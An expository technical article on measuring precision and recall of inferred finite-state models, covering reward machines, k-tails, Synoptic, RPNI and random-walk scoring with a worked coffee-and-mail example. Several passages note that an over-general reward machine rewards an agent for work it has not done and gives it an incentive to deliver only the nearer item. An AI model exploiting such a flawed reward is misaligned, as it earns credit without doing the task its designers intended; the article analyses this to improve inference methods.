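# Measuring over- and under-generalisation in inferred finite-state models

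## Two ways an inferred automaton can be wrong

A finite automaton is a mathematical model of a process that is always in one of a fixed number of states and changes state when an event occurs. Engineers use automata to describe which sequences of library calls a program may make, or the steps by which an order moves through a company. Often this description is missing or out of date. Model inference algorithms try to recover it by building an automaton that accounts for a finite set of recorded runs. Software engineers call this specification mining, and process mining applies similar methods to the logs of businesses and other organisations. These methods are now also used in artificial intelligence. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, turned the recorded runs of agents built on large language models into automata with between 7 and 43 states.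 Researchers in reinforcement learning infer reward machines, which are automata that determine when an agent earns a reward.

A finite set of runs does not determine how the automaton should treat unrecorded runs, so an inference algorithm can make two kinds of error. The inferred automaton over-generalises if it accepts sequences it should reject, and under-generalises if it rejects sequences it should accept. If the automaton describes a program, either error misleads anyone who relies on the description. If it is a reward machine, over-generalisation means that an agent receives reward for work it has not done, and under-generalisation means that it receives no reward for work it has done.

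### Traces, automata and their languages

A trace is a finite sequence of events from one run, and the alphabet $\Sigma$ is the finite set of events that can occur. *Rigorous Assessment of Model Inference Accuracy using Language Cardinality* (Clun, Shin and colleagues, 2024) defines a deterministic finite automaton as an alphabet, a set of states, one initial state, a subset of accepting states, and a transition function $\delta$ that gives the next state for each pair of current state and event. The automaton starts in the initial state and uses $\delta$ to move to the next state for each event in the trace. It accepts the trace if it ends in an accepting state and rejects it otherwise.

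The language of an automaton is the set of all traces it accepts. Two automata with quite different states can have the same language, and Walkinshaw and Bogdanov point out in *Automated Comparison of State-Based Software Models* that machines with similar states and transitions may have completely different languages. They therefore compare structure as well as language. For a machine that gives an agent rewards, language is what matters, because the agent's reward depends on which sequences the machine accepts, not on how many states it has.

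Fields differ on which states count as accepting. In the automata of Cho and colleagues, every state is accepting, and a trace fails only when the automaton reaches an event for which it has no transition. Every prefix of an accepted trace is therefore accepted too. This suits a record of what an agent tends to do next, but reward machines need a separate accepting state for tasks with a reward at the end, because completing only part of such a task earns nothing.

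### Reward machines

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment and learns from the rewards it receives. The standard theory assumes that the reward depends only on the current situation and action, but many ordinary tasks break that assumption. For example, arriving at an office may earn a reward only if the agent has already fetched the coffee, although its position is the same in both cases.

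Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, deal with this by giving the agent a small automaton, the reward machine, as a memory. At each step in the environment, a labelling function outputs a label, which is the set of relevant facts that are true at that moment, such as "at the coffee machine". The reward machine takes this label as input, moves to its next state and outputs a reward. In the general definition, the output is a reward function over environment states and actions, but in a simple reward machine it is a number. Their machine for coffee delivery has two working states, "no coffee yet" and "has coffee", plus terminal states that end the episode. It outputs 1 if the agent reaches the office with the coffee, and the episode ends with no reward if the agent steps on a decoration.

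The reward from such a machine can depend on the past only through distinctions that regular expressions can express, because finite automata recognise exactly the regular languages. The machine therefore cannot represent a reward that depends on how many times the agent has visited some place if that count has no upper bound.

*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) gives a more recent definition, which uses one accepting state for success and one rejecting state for unrecoverable failure. A goal trace ends the episode with the task done, a dead-end trace ends it with the task failed, and an incomplete trace has not ended it yet. A machine is valid for a goal trace if the run stops in the accepting state, for a dead-end trace if it stops in the rejecting state, and for an incomplete trace if it stops in neither. The agent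 receives a reward of 1 for a goal trace, −1 for a dead-end trace and 0 for an incomplete trace.

When a task gives a single reward at the end, its reward machine is a deterministic finite automaton with one accepting state, whose language is the set of label sequences that earn the reward. Membership in this language does not distinguish dead-end traces from incomplete ones, because both are outside it. A machine that enters a dead-end state too early in a run therefore gets the same result on that run as one that can still reach the accepting state. Membership is also not enough when a machine outputs several different rewards during a run, because the outputs themselves must be compared.

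### The delivery example

A small task based on the coffee-and-mail machine of Toro Icarte and colleagues illustrates the errors. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar task called CoffeeMail, in which the agent visits the coffee machine and the mail room in either order, then goes to the office. Let *a* stand for picking up coffee, *b* for picking up mail and *d* for delivering. The trace omits steps on which nothing relevant happens, and no two events happen at once. The agent earns the reward only if it has picked up both items before it delivers.

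In the original machine, an early visit to the office changes nothing, and the agent can go back for whatever it missed. Here the episode ends at the first *d*, so every finished trace is a possibly empty string of *a*'s and *b*'s followed by one *d*, and the agent cannot recover from a premature delivery.

The reference model is the intended machine, which accepts exactly those traces in which the string before *d* contains at least one *a* and at least one *b*. In the tables below, each row is a state, and each entry gives the next state for an event. "Paid" is the accepting state and "fail" the rejecting one. A run that enters "fail" stays there. Any event after "paid" would also lead to "fail", though the episode is over by then.

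**Intended machine**

| State | on *a* | on *b* | on *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | coffee | mail | fail |
| coffee | coffee | both | fail |
| mail | both | mail | fail |
| both | both | both | paid |

The loose machine accepts any non-empty string of *a*'s and *b*'s followed by *d*. It tracks whether the agent has picked something up, but not what.

**Loose machine**

| State | on *a* | on *b* | on *d* |
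|---|---|---|---|
| start | something | something | fail |
| something | something | something | paid |

The strict machine demands both items and, in addition, that the first event be *a*.

**Strict machine**

| State | on *a* | on *b* | on *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | coffee | fail | fail |
| coffee | coffee | both | fail |
| both | both | both | paid |

In the trace *ad*, the agent fetches coffee and delivers it without the mail. The intended machine goes from "start" to "coffee" to "fail", but the loose machine goes from "start" to "something" to "paid", so the agent is rewarded for delivering only the coffee. In *bad*, the agent fetches the mail, then the coffee, and delivers both. The intended machine ends in "paid", but the strict machine enters "fail" at the first event and stays there.

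Both faults are plausible. An algorithm produces the loose machine if it merges the intended machine's "coffee", "mail" and "both" states, an operation the next section examines. The strict machine can easily result from one-sided data. If every recorded successful run passed the coffee machine first, the data contain no evidence that the other order counts. Parac and colleagues (2026) warn that an agent that has begun to exploit a machine may collect successful traces along only one path.

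### Four kinds of trace, two ratios

Let $R$ be the reference model and $H$ the inferred one. Clun and colleagues divide the set of all possible traces into four parts, according to whether $R$ accepts the trace and whether $H$ does. These parts are the cells of the confusion matrix used to evaluate medical tests and other yes-or-no classifiers.

| Part | Accepted by | Loose machine | Strict machine |
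|---|---|---|---|
| True positives (TP) | $R$ and $H$ | *abd* | *abd* |
| False positives (FP) | $H$ only | *ad* | none |
| False negatives (FN) | $R$ only | none | *bad* |
| True negatives (TN) | neither | *d* | *ad* |

False positives are the over-generalisation and false negatives the under-generalisation. Language precision and language recall put each of them in proportion:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}.$$

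The denominator of precision is everything the inferred model accepts, and the denominator of recall is everything the reference model accepts. The loose machine accepts every trace that the intended machine accepts, so its recall is 1 and only its precision is lower. The strict machine has a precision of 1 but a lower recall.

A poor machine can easily get a perfect score on either precision or recall alone. A machine that accepts every trace has recall 1 because it misses nothing. Process miners call a model that allows any event at any time a "flower model", and Cho and colleagues report that standard process-mining algorithms produce models of this kind from agent traces. A machine that accepts only the recorded traces has precision 1, provided the records are correct, but it is useless for any run that is not an exact repeat. Used as a reward machine, the first would reward an agent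 for any behaviour, and the second would reward it only for exactly repeating a recorded success.

Real inference tools tend towards these extremes. Lo and Khoo, in *Software Specification Discovery*, tested several on the protocol a version-control program uses to communicate with a file server. sk-strings, an established learner, reached recall 1.000 with precision 0.225. It missed nothing, but more than three quarters of what its automaton generated was wrong. Their own tool, SMArTIC, which filters out erroneous traces and groups similar ones before learning, had slightly lower recall (0.981) and more than twice the precision (0.484).

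The opposite case appears in a worked example by Walkinshaw and Bogdanov, who compare a reference state machine for a fictional text editor with an inferred one on 52 test sequences. The machines agree on 48 sequences (92%), but 45 of those are sequences that both reject. The reference accepts seven sequences, and the inferred machine accepts only three of them. Its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.43, so it is much too narrow, which the agreement figure does not show. Precision and recall leave out true negatives because most random event sequences are invalid and any reasonable machine rejects them, so counting those rejections would obscure errors on the other sequences.

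The word "precision" needs care for the same reason. Cho and colleagues use it for the share of invalid traces that a model rejects, $TN/(TN+FP)$, which Walkinshaw and Bogdanov list as specificity. Precision in the usual sense is the share of accepted traces that are valid, and it can differ greatly from specificity. If a test contains 10 valid and 1,000 invalid traces, and a model accepts all 10 valid traces and 10 invalid ones, its specificity is 0.99 but its precision is 0.5. Cho and colleagues find that their automata reject every random trace and at least 99.9% of shuffled traces on the datasets they tested. This shows that the automata constrain the order of events, but not what share of the traces they accept is valid.

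The F-measure is a common way to combine precision and recall into one score, their harmonic mean $2PR/(P+R)$. On the figures above, sk-strings scores about 0.37 and SMArTIC about 0.65. The F-measure is useful for ranking tools, but it does not distinguish between the two errors, which have different consequences for a reward machine. An agent that trains on the loose machine has an incentive to deliver the nearer item, since that is the quickest way to the reward. An agent that trains on the strict machine may walk further than necessary, but whenever it earns the reward it has done the intended job.

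### The share of what?

In the text-editor example, "share" meant a share of 52 test sequences. Without a test set, we can't use a share of all traces instead, because there can be infinitely many. The agent can pick up coffee any number of times before it delivers, so the intended machine accepts *abd*, *aabd*, *aaabd* and so on without end. The loose machine also wrongly accepts infinitely many traces, such as *ad*, *aad*, *aaad* and the same sequences with *b* in place of *a*, so its precision would be infinity divided by infinity, which is undefined.

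Polyvyanyy, Solti and colleagues (2020) argue in *Monotone Precision and Recall Measures for Comparing Executions and Specifications* that any fixed value for that quotient would be arbitrary and the same for all infinite languages. Their example is two login procedures, one of which allows every sequence the other allows, and more. Both allow infinitely many sequences, so counting the sequences cannot distinguish them.

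Counting all traces equally does not work either, because there is no uniform distribution over an infinite list. If each trace had the same positive probability, the total would exceed 1; if each had probability zero, the total would be zero. As Clun and colleagues stress, an automaton defines only a set of traces, not a distribution over them. One possible way out is to take a limit over longer and longer traces, but the limit may not exist. If two languages agree on all traces of even length and disagree on all those of odd length, the share on which they agree at each length alternates forever between 1 and 0. *Regular Language Distance and Entropy* (2016) runs into this kind of problem when it extends the Jaccard distance, a standard measure of how little two finite sets overlap, to infinite regular languages, and has to adjust the definition to get a well-defined number.

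What is missing is a weighting. Give each trace $t$ a weight $w(t) \geq 0$, such that the sums below are finite and not zero, and both measures make sense again:

$$\text{precision}_w = \frac{\sum_{t \in L(R) \cap L(H)} w(t)}{\sum_{t \in L(H)} w(t)}, \qquad \text{recall}_w = \frac{\sum_{t \in L(R) \cap L(H)} w(t)}{\sum_{t \in L(R)} w(t)}.$$

Here $L(R)$ and $L(H)$ are the two languages. Using a finite test set means giving the test traces weight 1 and all others weight 0. Sampling traces at random or counting every trace up to some length corresponds to other choices of $w$.

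Even in the delivery example, precision depends heavily on how the traces are weighted. With all the weight on traces of two events, the loose machine has precision 0, because it accepts *ad* and *bd*, both wrongly. With all the weight on traces of three events, its precision is 0.5, because it accepts *aad*, *abd*, *bad* and *bbd*, of which two are right. If the traces are weighted by how often they occur in the runs of an agent that always collects both items, the same machine has precision 1.

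## How merging states creates both errors

An algorithm that infers an automaton has to decide when two different histories leave a process in the same state. State merging algorithms start from an automaton that accepts only the recorded traces, then merge some of its states. Merging two states that are separate in the reference model may make the result accept traces it should reject, and failing to merge two that are the same in the reference model may make it reject traces it should accept.

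The delivery example is small enough to count these errors by hand. Suppose an agent has earned the reward three times, with the traces *abd*, *bad* and *aabd*. Precision and recall also require a weighting, so in this section we give every trace of at most five events weight 1 and every longer trace weight 0. The intended machine accepts 22 traces with weight 1, of which two have three events, six have four and fourteen have five.

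### The prefix tree

A prefix is any initial part of a trace, including the empty one. The prefix tree has one state for each distinct prefix in the log and an arrow from each prefix to every prefix that is one event longer and continues it. Two traces share a path through the tree until they first differ. Our log has ten prefixes: the empty one, *a*, *b*, *aa*, *ab*, *ba*, *aab*, and the three complete traces, which are the accepting states. The tree accepts exactly the log, so its precision is 1 and its recall is 3/22.

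Merging can only add traces to this language. A merged state keeps the arrows of both its parts, so a run that reaches it by one prefix may continue as if it had arrived by the other. This is harmless if the two prefixes are equivalent, meaning that the reference model accepts the same continuations after both. In the intended machine, *a* and *aa* are equivalent because the agent has coffee and no mail after either one. The empty prefix and *a* are not equivalent, because the continuation *bd* earns the reward after *a* but not from the start.

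An inference algorithm can't check equivalence directly, because a log contains only a few of the possible continuations. It needs a proxy.

### k-tails

Biermann and Feldman published the best-known proxy in 1972, and many later tools build on it. Their algorithm, k-tails, compares prefixes only by what follows them within the next *k* events. Krka, Brun and Medvidovic (2014), in *Automatic Mining of Specifications from Invocation Traces and Method Invariants*, use a version with three steps:

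1. Build the prefix tree.
2. For each state, collect the sequences of up to *k* events that follow it in the log.
3. Merge all states whose collections are identical.

For the delivery log, the collections look like this:

| Prefix | One event ahead | Two events ahead |
|---|---|---|
| empty | *a*, *b* | *aa*, *ab*, *ba* |
| *a* | *a*, *b* | *ab*, *bd* |
| *aa* | *b* | *bd* |
| *b* | *a* | *ad* |
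| *ab*, *ba*, *aab* | *d* | none |
| *abd*, *bad*, *aabd* | none | none |

With *k* = 1 only the middle column counts. The first two rows agree, so the algorithm merges the empty prefix with *a*. It also merges *ab*, *ba* and *aab* into one state (call it "ready"), and the three complete traces into another ("paid"). Five states remain:

| State | on *a* | on *b* | on *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty or *a* (initial) | same state, or *aa* | *b*, or ready | reject |
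| *aa* | reject | ready | reject |
| *b* | ready | reject | reject |
| ready | reject | reject | paid |

Two entries give a choice of next states, because the initial state has kept the arrows of both states that were merged to form it. An automaton with such choices is nondeterministic, and it accepts a trace if at least one sequence of choices ends in an accepting state. This one accepts any number of *a*'s, including none, followed by *bd* or *bad*. These traces are usually written *a\*bd* and *a\*bad*, where the star means "any number of".

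Seven of those traces have at most five events: *bd*, *abd*, *aabd*, *aaabd*, *bad*, *abad* and *aabad*. Only *bd* is wrong, because the agent starts in the merged state, takes the arrow on *b* that belonged to the prefix *a*, and gets the reward for a delivery without coffee. Precision is 6/7 and recall is 6/22. The machine over-generalises by giving a reward for *bd* and under-generalises by giving none for *abbd*, which is a correct trace.

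With *k* = 2 the first two rows of the table differ, and the false merge disappears. The algorithm still merges the "ready" prefixes and the complete traces, but these merges add nothing to the language. The machine accepts only the three recorded traces, so its precision is 1 and its recall is 3/22. A larger *k* requires more agreement before a merge, which removes both false and true merges, so it reduces over-generalisation but increases under-generalisation.

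Neither setting finds the right merges. The prefixes *a* and *aa* are equivalent in the intended machine, but k-tails keeps them apart at both values of *k* because the agent never picked up a third coffee. Someone who knew the intended machine would merge *a* with *aa*, the three "ready" prefixes with one another, and the complete traces with one another. The resulting machine accepts *bad* and every trace with one or more *a*'s followed by *bd*, which makes four traces of at most five events. Its recall is 4/22, the highest that correct merging can reach on this log. The remaining under-generalisation comes from the log. In all three runs, the agent picked nothing up after it had both items, so no state in the tree has an arrow for that event. The *k* = 1 machine has higher recall only because its false merge let in the valid traces *abad* and *aabad*, along with the invalid *bd*.

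How k-tails compares continuations matters as much as *k*. Some versions count only continuations that finish a recorded trace. With *k* = 1, such a version merges the states reached by the empty prefix, *a*, *b* and *aa*, because no single event finishes a trace from any of them. The resulting automaton accepts exactly the same language as the loose machine.

| Continuations compared | *k* | Accepted traces | Of which right | Precision | Recall |
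|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| any | 1 | 7 | 6 | 6/7 | 6/22 |
| any | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3/22 |
| finishing a trace | 1 | 30 | 22 | 22/30 | 1 |
| finishing a trace | 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4/22 |
| finishing a trace | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3/22 |

The fourth row is the perfect merge. But to pick that row out of the five, one has to know the intended machine already.

### Splitting instead of merging: Synoptic

It is also possible to start from the loose end. Beschastnikh, Brun and colleagues (2011), in *Leveraging Existing Instrumentation to Automatically Infer Invariant-Constrained Models*, present Synoptic, a tool that begins with a very coarse model and splits its states until certain properties of the log hold. Synoptic looks for three kinds of property, which it calls temporal invariants, for every pair of event types *x* and *y*:

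- *x* is always followed by *y*, at some later point in the same trace.
- *x* is never followed by *y*.
- *x* always precedes *y*.

To find these invariants, Synoptic only has to count, for each pair of event types *x* and *y*, how many *x*'s have a later *y* and how many *y*'s have an earlier *x*. In the delivery log, all three *d*'s have an earlier *a*, so "*a* always precedes *d*" holds. No *b* has a later *b*, so "*b* is never followed by *b*" also holds.

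A Synoptic model puts events on the nodes, and the initial model has one node per event type. An arrow runs from one node to another if the first event comes immediately before the second anywhere in the log. For the delivery log, a run may start with *a* or *b*, an *a* may be followed by *a*, *b* or *d*, and a *b* may be followed by *a* or *d*. This model accepts *ad* and *bd*, neither of which earns the reward.

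Synoptic now checks the invariants against the model and finds a counterexample path for each one the model violates. For "*a* always precedes *d*", the counterexample is *bd*. The model allows this path because its single *b* node combines the first event of *bad* with the *b*'s that came just before a delivery. Synoptic removes the path by splitting the node into the *b*'s that came first in their run and the *b*'s that did not. It then does the same for the other violations, such as *ad*, which breaks "*b* always precedes *d*".

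Some splits are unnecessary, so Synoptic finishes by merging nodes of the same event type wherever this breaks no invariant. On this log, it always produces the same model, whatever the order of the splits. Merging the *b* of *bad* with the other *b*'s would make the model accept *bd* again, and merging the *a* of *bad* with another *a* would make it accept *ad* or *aad*, so these two nodes stay separate. All other nodes of the same event type merge, and the model accepts the same four traces as the perfect merge above.

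This result is better than that of Krka and colleagues' version of k-tails at either value of *k*, but some of the invariants exclude valid traces. "*a* always precedes *d*" is a rule of the task, but "*b* is never followed by *b*" holds only because the agent fetched the mail once in each of the three recorded runs. A model that satisfies the second invariant must reject *abbd* and *babd*, both of which the intended machine accepts. The coarse initial model already rejected *abbd*, because it had no arrow from *b* to *b*, but it accepted *babd*. Only nine of the 22 valid traces satisfy all the mined invariants, so no model that satisfies them can have a recall above 9/22. A single recorded *abbd* would remove the false rule.

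Beschastnikh and colleagues prove that the final model satisfies every invariant of these three kinds that holds in the log, and none that fails in the log. The proof covers only the log, so an invariant that holds there by accident constrains the model as much as a real rule of the process. They describe the choice of three kinds as a compromise. With no invariants, the algorithm would stop at the initial model, which is too permissive, and with every property that temporal logic can express, it would end close to the raw traces. Choosing the kinds of invariant therefore controls how much the model generalises, as choosing *k* does.

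Whether a Synoptic model over-generalises also depends on the reference it is compared with. In the Synoptic example of an online shop, the inferred model has an arrow from "invalid coupon" to "reduce price". The arrow correctly describes the program, which has that bug, but it is a false positive if the reference is what the shop wanted.

### What successful runs cannot settle

All the traces so far were successes. A successful trace proves that a machine is too narrow if the machine rejects it, but it can't prove that a machine is too broad. The loose machine accepts *abd*, *bad*, *aabd* and everything else the intended machine accepts, so no valid delivery an agent records will contradict it.

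Gold formalised this asymmetry in a 1967 theorem. In his setting, a learner receives traces of an unknown language one at a time, in an endless sequence that eventually includes every trace in the language, and guesses the language after each one. The learner succeeds if, from some point on, its guess is always correct. As Alves (2021) recounts in *Language learnability in the limit for general metrics*, Gold proved that no learner can succeed on every member of a family that contains all finite languages and at least one infinite language over the same alphabet. The regular languages are such a family.

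The proof considers a learner that succeeds on every finite language, and lists the traces of the infinite language as $t_1, t_2, t_3, \dots$ The learner first sees $t_1$ repeatedly. The target might be $\{t_1\}$, so the learner must eventually output that language. It then sees $t_1$ and $t_2$ in turn until it outputs $\{t_1, t_2\}$, after which $t_3$ is added, and so on. The full sequence presents the whole infinite language, and the learner changes its answer infinitely often. A learner that settles on the infinite language at some stage avoids this, but it fails on the finite language made up of the traces it had seen up to that point.

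A learner can avoid this problem if it can assume something about the target, for example that it must be the strict, intended or loose machine, each of which accepts everything the previous one accepts and more. The learner starts with the strict machine, moves to the intended one when it sees a paid trace that starts with *b*, and moves to the loose one when it sees a paid trace that lacks an item. It always ends at the right answer, because every wrong guess is too small and some successful trace will show this. In 1980 Angluin characterised the families of languages for which this kind of learning works. Roughly, each language in the family needs a finite set of tell-tale traces that no smaller language in the family contains.

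The value of *k* and the list of invariants serve as such assumptions. They come from the algorithm's designer, and positive traces can't confirm them.

The other solution is to use a different kind of data. *Diversity-Based Inference of Finite Automata* describes a second result from Gold's paper, in which a learner feeds symbols of its choice into an unknown black box and observes the output. If the box is a finite automaton, the learner can identify it in the limit. An agent in an environment is closer to this situation than a programmer with a log file, since the agent can try delivering the coffee alone and find out that nothing happens.

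### Negative traces

A negative trace is one that the reference model rejects. Software logs rarely contain any. Walkinshaw, Taylor and Derrick point out in *Inferring Extended Finite State Machine Models from Software Executions* that a recorded run of a program is positive by definition, since the program did it. Agents that learn from rewards do produce negative traces, because every episode that ends without the reward is one.

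RPNI (regular positive and negative inference), which Oncina and García published in 1992, uses negative traces to reject merges. It builds the prefix tree from the positive traces and goes through its states from the shortest prefix to the longest. It tries to merge each state with the states it has already settled on, in order. If the merged state has two arrows with the same event, RPNI merges their destinations too, and repeats this until the automaton is deterministic. Then it runs the negative traces. If the automaton accepts any of them, RPNI undoes the merge and tries the next one. A state that can't merge with any settled state becomes settled itself.

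Suppose RPNI is given the same three successes, plus the failures *d*, *ad* and *bd*, and every unfinished prefix of a success also counts as a failure. RPNI first tries to merge *a* with the empty prefix, which was the false merge of k-tails, and rejects the merge because the result accepts *bd*. It then tries *b* with the empty prefix and rejects that because the result accepts *ad*. Next it tries *b* with *a*. The result accepts none of the failures, so the merge stands, and the learner no longer distinguishes coffee from mail. The final machine accepts any two pick-ups, then any number of *b*'s, then *d*. It accepts twelve traces of at most five events, of which eight are right, so precision is 2/3 and recall is 8/22. One of the four wrong traces is *aad*, which has two coffees and no mail.

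If we add *aad* to the failures, RPNI rejects the merge of *b* with *a* and returns an automaton that accepts the same four traces as the perfect merge. Precision rises to 1 and recall falls to 4/22. Negative traces therefore help only if they include the particular failures that expose a false merge, and they don't help the automaton cover behaviour that no successful run contains. Given enough of both kinds of trace, RPNI provably returns the smallest correct automaton, but our log contains far too few.

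RPNI tries merges in a fixed order, and an early mistake constrains everything after it. Evidence-driven state merging, which Rodney Price used to become one of the two winners of the Abbadingo competition, makes the best-supported merge first. The original version scores a merge by counting the positive and negative labels that agree once the two states become one. Walkinshaw and colleagues have no negative traces, so they instead follow the paths out of both states in parallel and count the arrows that match.

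This second score is misleading on the delivery log. The empty prefix and *a* have four matches, three because both can continue with *abd* and one because both can continue with *b*. The empty prefix and *b* have only one. The highest-scoring first merge is therefore the false one, and once the algorithm has restored determinism, the automaton accepts *a\*bd* and *a\*bad*, the same language that k-tails gives with *k* = 1. More matching paths make a merge more plausible, but a single *bd* among the failures would have ruled this one out.

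Merging states to restore determinism can itself add traces. In the five-state machine that k-tails produced, it merges the state *aa* into the initial state and *b* into "ready". The machine then accepts any trace with exactly one *b*, any number of *a*'s on either side of it, and a *d* at the end. That makes ten traces, nine of them correct. Precision rises from 6/7 to 9/10 and recall from 6/22 to 9/22, but the procedure doesn't guarantee an improvement.

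Walkinshaw and colleagues use evidence-driven merging as the core of MINT, a tool for logs that record data with each event. In their example, the controller of a mine pump logs the water and methane levels along with events such as "turn on" and "low water". A plain automaton cannot represent these numbers. MINT trains a classifier, a program that predicts a category from data, to predict the next event from the recorded values. It combines these predictions with the merging to produce a deterministic machine whose transitions carry conditions on the data. The recorded data gives extra evidence about whether two histories are alike. If the delivery log recorded what the agent was holding at each step, the empty prefix and *a* would no longer look the same.

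### Which design choices raise precision and which raise recall

Krka and colleagues tested this idea on real software. They took nine Java libraries, recorded how eight applications used them, inferred models by several methods from the same recordings, and compared each model with a hand-checked reference model. (They estimated precision and recall from a thousand random traces each, a method that the next section examines.)

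The methods differ in how they decide that two points in a run are the same state. Plain k-tails uses only the order of calls. The others use program invariants, which are conditions on a program's internal variables, such as "the stack is not full". A separate tool, Daikon, infers these invariants from the recorded runs. SEKT is k-tails with the extra requirement that merged states satisfy the same invariants. CONTRACTOR++ ignores the order of the recorded calls and builds its states from the invariants alone. TEMI first builds a model from the invariants, then marks which of its transitions occurred in the recordings. The final model can include all the transitions or only the observed ones.

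These are the averages over eight of the libraries (CONTRACTOR++ ran out of memory on the ninth):

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| k-tails, *k* = 1 | 95% | 34% |
| k-tails, *k* = 2 | 98% | 33% |
| SEKT, *k* = 1 | 100% | 34% |
| CONTRACTOR++ | 97% | 75% |
| TEMI, all transitions | 99% | 75% |
| TEMI, observed transitions only | 99% | 65% |

The main weakness of k-tails here is under-generalisation, even at *k* = 1. Lo and Khoo found the opposite for sk-strings, whose automaton missed no valid behaviour but allowed mostly invalid behaviour, so these results don't justify calling state merging too loose or too strict in general. Krka and colleagues explain that client programs tend to call methods in a customary order, which k-tails treats as a rule. For a library that handles outgoing email, the k-tails model allows only one message per connection and has a recall of 20%, while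 TEMI with all transitions allows several messages and reaches 77%. Another library does not restrict the order of calls, but k-tails still infers enough restrictions to reduce its recall to 26%. The conditions on variables avoid this problem because they separate calls that change the program's state from those that only read it.

The trade-off in *k* is visible mostly in two libraries. On a stack data structure, raising *k* from 1 to 2 increases precision from 64% to 83%, and recall stays at 30%. On a file-transfer library, the same change increases precision from 61% to 96%, and recall falls from 31% to 29%. Krka and colleagues leave out larger values of *k* because recall fell with no notable gain in precision.

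For the stack, *k* = 2 still leaves a false merge. The algorithm merges the state of a capacity-one stack that has been emptied with that of a capacity-zero stack, because the next two calls and their results are the same. The merged model then allows a stack to change its capacity during a run. SEKT prevents this merge because different conditions hold in the two states, which raises precision to 97%. Recall stays at 30%, as expected, because SEKT's only change is to forbid merges.

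Some other experiments removed information, and the errors went the other way. When Krka and colleagues deleted a random 20% of the conditions, the average precision of TEMI with all transitions fell from 99% to 89% and its recall rose from 76% to 83%. (These averages leave out a different library than the earlier ones, so the starting recall isn't 75%.) Fewer conditions distinguish fewer states, much as a smaller *k* does. TEMI restricted to observed transitions kept its precision of 99%. Similarly, CONTRACTOR++ lost 25% of its precision on average, and gained 10% in recall, when it treated a call as the same event whether it returned "true" or "false". Irrelevant conditions have the opposite effect. When CONTRACTOR++ had no filter to remove them, its recall on the email library dropped from 78% to 24% while its precision rose from 88% to 100%.

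So restrictions on merging improve precision, and the large gain in recall came from better evidence about what a state is. This evidence is not always available, because it requires access to the program's variables. Krka and colleagues had that access because they could instrument the libraries. In his thesis *Model Inference and Comparison for Software Evolution in Large Component-Based Systems*, Hendriks (2024) works with the logs of a chip-machine manufacturer and lists over-generalisation and hard-to-configure settings as limitations of the existing heuristic learners. He replaces the heuristics with knowledge of how the system divides into components, which is also an assumption from outside the log.

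Where no such knowledge exists, one can combine the results of several algorithms. In *Synergizing Specification Miners through Model Fissions and Fusions*, Le, Le and colleagues run seven miners, including all those in the table above. They break each automaton down into simple ordering rules of the kind Synoptic uses, then build one automaton from a selection of those rules. Keeping every rule that at least one miner's automaton satisfies gives the strictest model, and keeping only the rules that all seven automata satisfy gives the most permissive. Their tool averages 90.57% precision and 54.58% recall on 13 library classes. When its parameters were tuned manually, the best configuration reached 71.82% recall, but precision fell to 83.35%.

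## Scoring with a finite set of test traces

With both the reference model and the inferred one, we can estimate precision and recall as Krka and colleagues did, by generating traces, running them through the models and counting the disagreements. The counting is easy, but someone has to choose the traces, and that choice fixes the weights $w(t)$ in the formulas for precision and recall.

### Trace similarity

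A popular way to produce the traces is trace similarity, which David Lo and Siau-Cheng Khoo developed to test specification miners. Lo and Khoo (2006), in *QUARK*, presented a framework that takes a miner and an automaton of the user's choice and measures how well the miner recovers the automaton. As Lo and Khoo (2006) explain in *Towards Better Quality Specification Miners*, two of the measures come from random walks:

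1. Start at the initial state of the inferred model. At each state, pick one of the outgoing transitions at random and write down its event, until the walk reaches an end state. The events form one trace.
2. Repeat this until a stopping rule ends the sampling.
3. Run the traces through the reference model. The share that it accepts is the estimated precision.
4. Swap the two models and do the same again. The share of the reference model's traces that the inferred model accepts is the estimated recall.

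The traces in step 4 are new, because a miner that merely memorised its input would get perfect recall on the traces it learned from.

Walkinshaw and Bogdanov object that the method doesn't penalise a machine that accepts too much, because it uses only accepted traces. That would be true if all the traces came from the reference model, but the traces for precision come from the inferred model and can include any wrong trace it accepts.

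Lo and Khoo use probabilistic automata, in which each transition carries the probability that a run takes it. The walk follows these probabilities, so more probable traces appear more often in the sample. An ordinary automaton has no transition probabilities, so the evaluator has to supply them, for example by giving every transition out of a state the same chance.

### How the walk sets the score

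The delivery example is simple enough that we can calculate the score exactly. A random walk on the loose machine must start with a pick-up. At each later step, it takes *d* with probability $q$ and otherwise picks up one more item. Coffee and mail are equally likely at every pick-up.

The probability that a trace has exactly $n$ pick-ups is $q(1-q)^{n-1}$. The trace is wrong if all $n$ are of the same kind, which has probability $2 \cdot 2^{-n} = 2^{-(n-1)}$. The probability of a wrong trace is therefore

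$$\sum_{n \geq 1} q(1-q)^{n-1}\, 2^{-(n-1)} = \frac{q}{1-\frac{1-q}{2}} = \frac{2q}{1+q},$$

and the precision is

$$1 - \frac{2q}{1+q} = \frac{1-q}{1+q}.$$

| Probability of *d* at each step | Average number of pick-ups | Precision of the loose machine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.82 |
| 1/3 | 3 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 0.11 |

The machine and its language are the same in all three rows. Its errors are the traces with only one kind of item, which long walks rarely produce. By choosing $q$, an evaluator can obtain any precision between 0 and 1. The equal-chance rule gives the middle row, since three transitions leave the state "something", but nothing about the task makes $q = 1/3$ the right value.

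Recall also depends on the walk. The strict machine accepts a correct trace if and only if the trace starts with *a*, so if the walk on the intended machine starts with *a* with probability $p$, the strict machine's recall is $p$. Recall is 0.5 if the choice is fair and 0.9 if the walk chooses coffee nine times out of ten. Clun and colleagues measured how sensitive trace similarity is to such choices on 82 models, and the next section gives their results.

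### When to stop, and how far off the estimate can be

Lo and Khoo stop sampling when the walks have used every transition at least $N$ times, or when the number of traces reaches a cap. In their experiments $N$ is 10 and the cap is 10,000 traces. The rule resembles the standard requirement in software testing that tests exercise every branch of a program. It prevents the sample from missing a rarely used part of the automaton. In *SMArTIC*, Lo and Khoo (2006) argue that it makes the set of traces "statistically sound".

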